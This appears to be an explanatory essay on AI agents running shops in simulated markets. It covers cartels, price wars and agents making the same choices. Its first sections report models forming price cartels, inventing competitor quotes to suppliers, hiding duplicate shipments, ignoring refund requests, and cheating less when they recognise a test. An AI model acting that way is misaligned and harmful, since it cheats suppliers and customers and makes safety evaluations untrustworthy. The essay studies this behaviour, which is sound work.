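Comparing the July and September sellers gives no sign that the cartels made the July sellers as a group much richer. Effective cartels should have protected them from competition, but Opus 5 earned 37% less than it had alone, a bigger drop than any September seller's. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 23% was close to those of GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and Kimi K3 ended with only about $3,200. The comparison is rough because the models differ in how well they buy and manage stock.

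GPT-5.5 is the best example of an agent that did well without misconduct. It never joined a cartel in the five June games, finished ahead of Fable 5, and quoted real prices when it negotiated with suppliers. It had already beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes GPT-5.5, described its tactics as clean. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Andon Labs' later account agrees with his.

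A seller that refuses to join a cartel can profit from the cartel's high prices, just as a kiosk earns more by undercutting a rival that charges 5.5 than by matching it. So GPT-5.5 may have won partly because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 kept their prices high. Its success shows that an honest agent can beat colluding ones, but if all the agents were honest, they might still earn less than a cartel that held together.

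Running the shop well probably mattered more than any agreement. Andon Labs attributes high scores on *Vending-Bench 2* mainly to working steadily through the whole year and finding stock at good prices. Opus 4.8 failed at both buying and selling. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine nearly empty. In the Arena, it charged far more than its rivals for a Coke, which it described as "premium positioning", even after customers stopped buying.

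### Invented quotes and unpaid refunds

The September agents had stopped colluding with rivals, but all three deceived their suppliers. They usually invented a better offer. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had agreed with one distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were what its old distributor had charged. It also claimed that a three-week relationship had lasted several months. In another game, its supplier had refused it a discount, so it told a new supplier that it was already paying the prices it had asked for. The new supplier matched them.

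Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 whether it could "match $2.45", then told another supplier that the first one already charged $2.45. When suppliers sent Grok the same shipment twice, it didn't tell them, and it recorded keeping quiet as a policy in its notes. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

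Models often recall figures incorrectly, so a false price isn't always a lie. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies, but it makes the reported cases fairly convincing.

Opus 4.6 had used this method before. Inc. reports that it promised a supplier exclusive orders of more than 500 units a month and claimed that other distributors were offering crisps for 50 to 80 cents. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 had already bought from competitors. Claude World also reports that a supplier that was told the same story had cut its prices by 40% but received only one more order.

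For one owner, this kind of lying is easy and effective. If many shops do it, suppliers will learn to ignore quotes from rivals, and an honest shop with a real offer will find it harder to get a discount. Suppliers are also the least able to notice it, because each sees only its own emails.

Customers lost money too, mainly through refunds they didn't receive. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over its six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still came first. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and effort and carried no clear penalty. Unlike Opus 4.6, though, it didn't promise refunds and then withhold them.

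### What a new version changes

Between February and September, the conduct of Claude models moved back and forth from one version to the next. The table shows five of the models Andon Labs tested.

| Model | Price agreements with rivals | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a four-seller cartel | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined some | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games | Yes |
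| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None in four games | Yes |

Models that colluded more did not consistently lie more, so a test for one behavior is a poor guide to the other. Models from the same company also behaved differently. GPT-5.5 neither colluded nor lied, and GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and GPT-6 Sol deceived suppliers.

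Moving a shop to a newer model may therefore change how it treats suppliers and rivals, even if its instructions stay the same. The developer's tests may not give the owner enough warning. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of the cartels and invented quotes. Both results can be true, because a model that rarely deceives anyone in general audits can still do so often when it has a year to pursue profit.

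### How much weight the games can bear

Each comparison rests on only a few games, but some of the differences are unlikely to be luck. If Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were equally inclined to collude, a split of six games out of six against none out of four would occur by chance about once in 200 times. The two models faced different rivals, though, which may explain some of the difference, because a rival's invitation can start a cartel.

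The evidence on Fable 5 is weaker. Andon Labs acknowledged that five games were few and ran 24 more simulations of other businesses. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two equally collusive models would show a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. Differences in money are often even less certain. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's single-player average, so Opus 5's lead of $1,947 over Opus 5.5 could easily be chance.

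The instruction may also have pushed the agents into misconduct. Andon Labs told them to put money first and gave them no effective supervisor. TechRepublic reports that agents could write to management, but every message got the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon". It argues that companies make the same mistake when they set a hard target and offer no real way to raise a problem. Owners have given real AI-run shops margin objectives that are not very different from this instruction, although Andon Labs has set some limits on conduct in its later tests with real customers.

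The threat of shutdown is more unusual, and it doesn't clearly favour cartels. An agent that must beat its rivals gains nothing from an agreement that enriches all of them equally. If each kiosk's agent tried only to maximise its profit lead over the other, both would charge 3.25, which is below the competitive price of 4, and earn about 15.2 a day instead of 18. Such agents would agree on a high price mainly to break the agreement. Some of the broken promises in the Arena may therefore result from agents trying to beat each other, and cartels between shops that only want to make money could last longer.

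The hardest objection to answer is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", and an agent that thinks this way might treat real customers better. Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, replies that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that AI models can tell a test from a real business. Dealing with real people has not guaranteed good conduct either, since one agent in Bottleneck Labs' test sent false invoices to strangers.

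Recognising a test can also make an agent behave better. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instruction began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

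Opus 5.5 may have turned down cartels because it suspected that someone was checking. Anthropic's audits offer some evidence against this. Anthropic looked for cases in which a model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. It found them in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5 (quoted in cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A rise that small can hardly explain a change from cartels in every game to none, unless the Arena looks much more like a test than the audits do.

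Fable 5.2 recognised *Vending-Bench 2* when Andon Labs tested it in November. It remembered the paper on the benchmark, including that each product has a set price sensitivity and base level of sales, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it mistook customer complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid 40% more than necessary for its goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, behind the new leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, with $16,484. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result, and 新智元 also mentions weak bargaining and poor memory.

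## When do AI sellers undercut each other until shops fail?

Customers who almost always buy the cheapest option, like those in Vending-Bench Arena, can push prices so low that no shop covers its fixed costs.

Take two shops that sell identical goods to 20 customers a day. Each item costs the shop 1.00, and each shop pays a daily overhead of 2. At equal prices each sells ten items, so each has to charge at least 1.20 to break even. But if one shop charges 1.19, all 20 customers go there. It makes 1.80 after overhead, and the other loses 2.

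The overhead doesn't stop the cuts, because a shop pays it whether or not it sells anything. Suppose one shop charges 1.10, the lowest price at which a shop with all 20 customers breaks even. Its rival sells nothing and loses its overhead of 2 a day. By charging 1.09, the rival would take all the customers and lose only 0.20, so it cuts its price again. The shops keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 1.00 and both lose nearly 2 a day.

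Joseph Bertrand showed in 1883 that sellers of identical goods end up charging what the goods cost them. The two kiosks avoided this because their drinks weren't quite interchangeable. When the goods are identical, neither shop can stay open without charging more than the competitive price.

### Price wars that end with a jump

Real price wars often stop before anyone fails. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, by Maskin and Tirole, explains how with a model of two sellers who take turns setting a price for an identical good. In the main example, the good costs nothing to make, there are seven possible prices (0 to 6, say), and combined profit is highest at 3.

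In one equilibrium, a seller that finds its rival at 5 charges 4. The rival then charges 3, and the price falls step by step to 0. At 0, each seller wants the other to raise its price first, because a seller that jumps to 5 sells nothing while its rival charges 4. If both sellers are very patient, the one whose turn it is jumps to 5 70% of the time and otherwise stays at 0. After a jump, the cuts begin again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described it in 1925. Over a full cycle, each seller earns just over half of what it would earn if both stayed at 3.

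The same two sellers could keep charging 3 indefinitely if each expected a cut to start a price war. In the cycle, each cuts because it expects the other to cut anyway. Whether sellers undercut each other therefore depends on their expectations about each other as well as on costs and customers. An AI agent's expectations depend on its training and instructions.

Petrol retailing is the best-known case. According to Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, prices in the country's five largest cities rise sharply and then fall slowly, for reasons unrelated to wholesale costs. In 2025 a cycle lasted about a week in Perth and five weeks in Sydney. Perth's cycles are close to the textbook pattern, with one day of increases and six of cuts. In Sydney the average price recently took about two weeks to reach its peak, perhaps because stations waited for others to raise prices first. Cycles have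 mostly stopped in four of the five cities since war in the Middle East disrupted the oil market in late February 2026.

A price cycle alone doesn't prove that sellers are undercutting each other. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) points out that a single seller might also vary its price over time to charge more to customers who don't shop around.

### Five shops and thirty customers a day

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested what language models do in a market where shops can fail. Five shops sell the same good for 365 simulated days. Each starts with 500 in cash and pays 1 per item, 2 a day in overhead, and a daily tax of 5% of its cash. About 30 customers arrive each day. Each looks at a few randomly chosen shops and buys from the cheapest.

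Each day the agent sees its own results for the last three days and some of its rivals' latest prices, then sets a price and orders stock. A shop whose cash falls below zero closes permanently, and no new shop can open. Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times, so each figure below covers 15 shops. Here each customer compared three shops.

| Model running all five shops | Shops that failed | Average price at the end |
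|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini shops undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Only two of the 15 survived, so at least one of the three runs ended with no shops. The survivors charged more than three times what the good cost them.

The Sonnet shops kept their prices steady without being told to. Karten and colleagues describe their price as near cost, but five shops with six customers each need to charge only 1.33 to break even. The Sonnet shops survived because they kept prices supracompetitive, by the definition used for the kiosks.

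### Why more comparison led to more failures

Shops failed more often when customers compared more of them. Karten and colleagues put this down to fiercer undercutting. The customers' rule has a similar effect even if no shop changes its price. This is how 30 customers divide among five shops with five different prices:

| Shops each customer compares | Cheapest shop | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
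|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When customers compare three shops, the two most expensive sell them nothing. A shop that sells nothing and orders no stock runs out of cash after 51 days, mainly because the tax takes 25 on the first day. Without the tax, it would last 250 days. Each failure also makes competition harsher, because once only three shops are left, customers who compare three see them all, and they all buy from the cheapest.

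### Shops told to hold their prices

Karten and colleagues then gave some of the shops, the "stabilising firms", different instructions: never sell below unit cost plus overhead, never follow rivals in cutting prices, and order only what they expected to sell. These firms also reviewed a few of their own best days before each decision.

When each customer looked at only one shop, three stabilising firms out of five brought failures down to between 13% and 20%, depending on the model. The shops that still failed must have ordered too much stock or set needlessly low prices. Undercutting can't have caused these failures, because every shop got the same share of customers whatever it charged.

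When customers compared three shops and three of the five firms were stabilising, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT shops still failed. For GPT, that was a higher failure rate than with no stabilising firms. With all five stabilising, failures among the Gemini shops fell to 7%. When customers compared all five shops, more than 65% of the shops failed whichever model ran them, even if all five were stabilising.

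This is partly because customers who compare every price all buy from the cheapest shop. If one stabilising firm holds its price at 1.50 and another at 1.60, both are following the instruction, but the second sells nothing. A price floor prevents sales at a loss, but it doesn't give every shop enough customers. With customers like these, five shops can survive only by charging exactly the same price or by taking turns to be cheapest, and both would be hard without coordination.

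Training worked better than instructions, at least over a short period. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Its stability score, which combines shop survival with steady prices, rose from 0.39 to 0.64 when all five shops were stabilising, and reached 0.62 in a harder mix of shops. The survival rate of ordinary competitors rose from zero alongside the untrained model to 68% alongside the trained one. Prices settled near 2.00.

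These training markets lasted only 32 days. With the usual 500 in starting cash, a shop that bought and sold nothing would still have about 65 left at the end. The training evidently taught the model to stop wasting money, but 32 days is too short to show that the shops would last a year.

### The same model held prices high elsewhere

Most earlier experiments with language models ended in high prices, but Gemini 3 Flash has produced both high prices and shop failures. In a market built by Bichler and colleagues, where the cheapest seller got every sale, four copies of the model kept prices at the maximum allowed. In *Agent Bazaar*, 13 of 15 Gemini shops failed. So neither the model nor customers' preference for the cheapest shop is enough to cause a collapse.

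The *Agent Bazaar* shops pay for stock before they sell it, whereas agents in the earlier pricing experiments paid only for the units they sold. An unsold item has already cost a shop 1.00, so a shop that is short of cash gains by selling it for 0.80.

An agent that cares about next year has a reason to avoid a price war if its rivals are permanent, but it may have a reason to start one if it can drive them out. A shop that shares the customers equally at a price of 1.94 makes about 3.60 a day before the tax, whereas a sole survivor that sells to all 30 customers at 3.42 makes about 70. *Agent Bazaar* doesn't show that the agents planned for this, but a capable agent could work it out.

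Agents in the two markets also saw different information. The four Gemini agents that held the highest price had a long record of every seller's prices, while a shop in *Agent Bazaar* saw three days of its own results and some of its rivals' prices. Seeing fewer of the rivals' prices may matter more than having a shorter record, since hiding rivals' prices lowered prices. The length of the record probably isn't the main reason the markets differed, because prices stayed high when Bichler and colleagues shortened it.

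The choice of model also matters, since Sonnet shops survived under the same rules that ruined Gemini shops. A model's reasoning setting can make a large difference too. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), models sold to 24 simulated customers against three simple pricing programs. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with no reasoning and $1,936 with a high reasoning setting. With more reasoning, it lost fewer customers but more often charged less than customers would have paid, so it's hard to say whether more reasoning would have saved the GPT shops in *Agent Bazaar*.

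A shop can fail even when prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues paired two GPT-5.6 Terra agents, one with a full price record and one with a summary. Without reasoning, both charged the maximum in almost every period and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, prices stayed nearly as high, but the agent with the full record took 96% of the profit. These were single runs in a market where no seller could go bankrupt. In a real market, the other seller would probably have closed with prices still close to the monopoly level.

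### How far to trust the collapse

The result for Gemini is fairly solid despite the small number of runs, because 13 of the 15 shops failed, so at least three of the five must have failed in every run. The GPT result is weaker, because ten failures could mean that every shop failed in two runs and none failed in the third.

The failure rates are a poor forecast for real shops. A 5% daily tax on cash leaves almost no reserve for a bad month. If the Sonnet shops shared the customers equally, each would end up holding only about 73. The shops also could not close early, which a sensible owner would do. And the customers had no price above which they would refuse to buy, so the survivors might have charged even more.

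Differences between products seem more likely to reduce these failures than to worsen them, although Karten and colleagues think that the complexity of real markets, including such differences, would probably make the failures worse. A shop with a better location or an unusual product keeps some customers when a rival undercuts it, which weakens the incentive to keep cutting prices. The shops most at risk are those selling standard goods through a website or shopping agent that ranks every offer by price.

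### Who loses from a price war

In a price war, owners lose first, and customers gain until it ends. If a shop charges 0.90 during the war instead of the Sonnet shops' 1.94, a customer who buys every day saves 1.04 a day. If a sole survivor then charges 3.42, the same customer pays 1.48 a day more than at 1.94. The customer would save 52 over a 50-day war, then lose those savings after about 35 days at the higher price.

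Some failures do customers no harm. One shop with all 30 customers could break even by charging 1.07, whereas five shops sharing them would need to charge 1.33 because customers have to cover five shops' overheads. If the goods are identical, the other four shops only add costs. Customers are harmed when the last shop has no rivals left and raises its price.

New shops could limit that price. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* (1988), the companion to Maskin and Tirole's paper on prices, studies a market with room for only one profitable firm. The firm that gets the market keeps its profit too low to attract a challenger. If firms can revise their decisions quickly, almost no monopoly profit remains, because a challenger would lose money only briefly before taking over.

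AI agents could make challenges like this more common by making it cheaper to open a shop, especially online. But in the model, the established firm gives way when challenged. An agent running that firm could instead drop its price to 1.07 on the day a newcomer opens and raise it again after the newcomer fails. Owners who expect this would stay away, even if opening a shop cost almost nothing. If they kept opening shops anyway, customers would get low prices, but one owner after another would fail.

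### A price floor can also serve a cartel

Owners who want to avoid bankruptcy and owners who want a cartel can give their agents very similar instructions. In the stable runs of *Agent Bazaar*, prices ended between 1.45 and 2.69, although five equal shops need only 1.33. Telling an agent never to sell below cost protects its shop from ruin, but telling it never to match rivals' price cuts also helps keep prices high, because this reduces the competitive pressure to lower them.

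*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which people designed pricing programs. Their instructions included tips for avoiding price wars, such as returning to the maximum price when the price would otherwise fall too low, and raising the price after winning a sale. A seller who wanted to restore a cartel's price could use the same tips.

The overall score in *Agent Bazaar* is the average of stability, resistance to fraud, the share of shops that survive, and profit. It doesn't include what customers pay in the five-shop market, so a cartel that held a steady high price and kept every shop open would score very well. Resistance to fraud is measured in a separate market, where one dishonest agent sells poor used cars under several identities. The trained Qwen model came first of 20 with an overall score of 0.79, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT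 5.4 at 0.38.

Even a rule meant to help customers can make it easier for sellers to raise prices. Petrol prices in Germany used to change up to 22 times a day on average, according to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. To make prices easier to follow, the government has allowed stations to raise them only at noon since April 1, 2026, though stations can cut them at any time. Early evidence in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) suggests that the rule increased margins on petrol by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. One possible reason is that stations can now all raise prices at noon, so none has to go first and wait for its rivals to follow.

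## Do separately owned agents make the same choices?

A shop can escape a price war by selling something its neighbours don't. That works only if the agents running the shops choose differently.

Suppose ten shops on one street each have room for one new product. Every day 60 people want coffee and 40 want juice, and nobody accepts the other drink. If all ten shops' agents choose coffee because it has more buyers, each shop sells six cups a day and 40 people get nothing. Any one shop could then sell 40 juices a day if it alone switched. If six shops sold coffee and four sold juice, every shop would sell ten drinks and all 100 people would get the one they wanted.

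Agents that try to anticipate one another can still all make the same choice. If each agent expects the other nine to stock coffee and therefore chooses juice, all ten stock juice. Choosing at random works much better. If each agent independently picks coffee with 60% probability, all ten pick it only 0.6% of the time, and on average fewer than one of the 100 people misses out.

Herding like this has three possible causes. Agents may copy each other, as when a newcomer sees nine coffee shops and takes them as evidence that coffee sells. They may react to the same signal, such as a forecast of cold weather. Or they may share a model, which gives them the same answer to the same question even if they can't see each other's choices or a forecast. Copying takes time, because somebody has to go first, whereas agents with a shared model can all make the same choice on the first day. Hiding agents'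 choices from each other would stop the copying, but it wouldn't stop herding caused by a shared model.

### A better tool can leave both shops worse off

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. The usual worry is that one unexpected shock could hit every user at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared tool can do harm even without such a shock. In its model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that is the same for every firm that uses it.

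Choosing stock can work the same way. Suppose a wholesaler offers a long list of new products and sells each one to only one shop on the street. One product will be a hit that earns 100 a week, and the rest will earn nothing. Two shops choose one product each, in random order. An owner who chooses personally picks the hit half the time. A rented agent picks it 60% of the time, and when its first choice is wrong, its second choice is right 30% of the time. Two owners' mistakes are unrelated, but two copies of the agent rank the products in the same order.

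If both shops rent the agent, whichever goes first earns 60 on average. The other has to take the agent's second choice, which is the hit only 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3). If both owners choose for themselves, the one who goes first earns 50, and the other earns 25.

| Who chooses the product | Average for a shop using the agent | Average for a shop whose owner chooses | Both shops together |
|---|---|---|---|
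| Both owners | – | 37.5 | 75 |
| One agent, one owner | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Both agents | 36 | – | 72 |

Each owner earns more by renting the agent, whatever the neighbour does: 45 instead of 37.5 if the neighbour doesn't rent it, and 36 instead of 35 if the neighbour does. So both rent it, and both earn less than they did before it existed, because the shop that chooses second no longer benefits from an independent judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly natural conditions on the errors in rankings, some better tool will have this effect however good the firms' own judgement is. A much better tool is still worth sharing. If the agent found the hit 80% of the time, the two shops would earn 86 together, compared with 75 without it.

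The loss in this example is only 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Some individuals may still lose a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Independent judges would probably have rejected some of those applicants too, because they were unsuitable. But a new supplier that most models underrate could similarly struggle to find a shop that will buy from it.

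### How alike are the models?

Kim and colleagues also compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Some agreement above a third is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A greater concern is that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. An owner who switches to another company's model for a different opinion may therefore get the same one.

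Different models give similar answers even to open-ended questions, which leave more room for variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such questions to more than 70 models and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

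Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will score fairly high for similarity. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request made the answers more varied. They accept that some topics produce very uniform answers. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

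The most useful comparison for shops includes both people and models, and gives some of them a reason to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a car manufacturer. Some only had to give a valid answer. The researchers told others they would earn a reward for matching an unseen partner, or for differing from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

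| Partners | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models interpreted the task correctly. When they had to make different choices, their responses described choosing something obscure, but copies of the same model often chose the same obscure thing. Models that reason before answering did better, as did models that first listed many valid answers and then picked one at random. Using two different models reduced unwanted matches by two thirds, but humans still had fewer.

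Ideas for new products show a similar pattern. Deng, Brucks and Toubia note in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) that ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less varied than ideas from separate people. According to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), AI may give each entrepreneur a wider range of ideas while making different entrepreneurs' ideas more alike. Each owner would see the wider range but not the similarity to other owners' ideas.

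### Fifty drivers and one warning

A shared model matters more when all its users receive the same message. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads once a day for 60 days. The trip took 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes if everyone used the same one, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own last five trips and a daily message sent to all of them.

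| Daily message | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers would see it and switch | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every morning, so the traffic jam moved to the other road each day. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on the same road day after day. Their usual explanation was that the other road was about to fill up, but it never did because they all stayed away. Any one of the 47 drivers on the crowded road could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by joining the three on the other road, but the jam was still there after 100 days.

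The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning lengthened trips by only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini shortened trips with the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its normal reasoning setting jammed one road even with the tip alone.

Sending different messages to different agents shortened trips. In groups of 20, trips took 65 minutes when five agents got the warning and the other 15 got yesterday's times. They took 71 minutes when no agents got the warning and 95 minutes when all of them did.

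People handled the same game easily. Twelve groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip with the warning. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and this variety probably kept the roads balanced.

Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in groups of 20 and gave everyone the tip and the warning.

| Group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Whole group |
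|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

As the agents crowded onto one road, people increasingly took the other. This helped the agents too, since an all-agent group averaged 96 minutes, but people gained most. If shops behaved like this, owners who had delegated to the most popular model would lose out. A shopkeeper who made her own decisions could do well by noticing what the agents avoided.

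### Spare capacity that nobody used

Good news can cause crowding as easily as a warning can. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent computing jobs to two servers. In the main test, nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it. The large server could do six jobs and the small one two. The large server had just recovered from a failure, and all nine agents saw a record of it completing a job.

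Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna sent practically every request to the large server, as did Claude Opus 5.5 apart from a few refusals. They completed about six jobs per group. Sending seven requests to the large server and two to the small one would have completed eight. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent too many requests to the small one, and completed 4.9 jobs. If the other eight agents choose the large server, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there and is certain to succeed at the small one.

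The agents in each group had received identical text, so Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's text, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one.

| Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
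| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving each agent a different number spread the jobs out for Sol and Gemini. Sol seems to have invented its own rule. In a separate trial, it never used the small server when its number was below 0.7, but used it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Giving every agent the same number couldn't help, because it moved the whole group at once. Both models sent almost the same total share of requests to each server whether the numbers matched or differed, so the improvement came from agents in the same group choosing differently. Haiku ignored the numbers, though it followed them perfectly when the researchers told every agent which numbers meant which server.

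Crowding didn't always reduce the amount of work completed. When only six jobs were left, or the agents had one more round to submit them, Haiku and Luna completed everything the two servers could have done, even though nearly every agent chose the large one.

### Choosing a supplier

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents hire from 20 haulage firms every day for a simulated month. On the first day, between 14 and 37 agents, depending on the run, had the same first choice. GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all favoured the same haulier when given the same set to choose from. In the market the paper describes in most detail, that haulier was the cheapest of the very reliable established firms, so each agent had a sensible reason to choose it.

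The market then corrected much of the crowding. Full hauliers turned work away and raised their prices, which pushed agents towards cheap newcomers with no customer ratings. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. As the crowding eased, the average price rose by about 80% and the owners' gain from each shipment halved.

Splitting the 50 agents among the three companies' models had no clear effect, although five runs were too few to rule out a modest one. By contrast, showing each haulier's remaining capacity cut the share of first choices going to the three most popular hauliers by about a third and doubled the owners' gains.

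This differs from the server test, where news of spare capacity caused the crowding, because the nine server agents all chose at once. The freight agents chose one after another, and the figure for remaining capacity changed with each booking, so later agents could see what earlier ones had left.

### When the customers use agents too

Shopping agents can concentrate demand on a few products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models pages of eight products and asked them to buy one. The models never chose certain brands of stapler. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. All three were more likely to choose products in the top row of the page, but they differed in which columns they were more likely to choose from. When Google replaced a preview of its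 Gemini model with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the row the model was more likely to choose from changed from the bottom to the top.

The request for something that would suit "a typical person" exaggerates the concentration somewhat, because real customers would mention a budget or a favourite brand. Still, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites several early studies that suggest agents' purchases may be more uniform than people's.

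Agents may also stop looking too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents asked restaurants' and contractors' agents for offers. The customers' agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A shop selling to such agents gains more from replying quickly than from lowering its price or improving its product. When searches returned 100 results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may consider more offers, but the problem is serious enough that *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a test for it before measuring what the model prefers.

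Uniform buying could also hide the shops' mistake. If shopping agents sent the 40 juice drinkers to buy coffee because a typical person likes it, each of the ten shops would sell ten cups. The 40 customers would be less happy, but the shops' agents would see no unmet demand in their sales figures and so no reason to stock juice.

### Where similarity helps, and what carries over to shops

Matching choices sometimes help both owners and customers. Shops and suppliers save work if they use the same order forms, product codes and delivery times, and customers benefit if any shop's refill fits any bottle. Ballestero and colleagues' results suggest that agents could settle on such standards with little or no discussion, since even two different models matched more often than two people did. The same ability may also help sellers arrive at a common high price.

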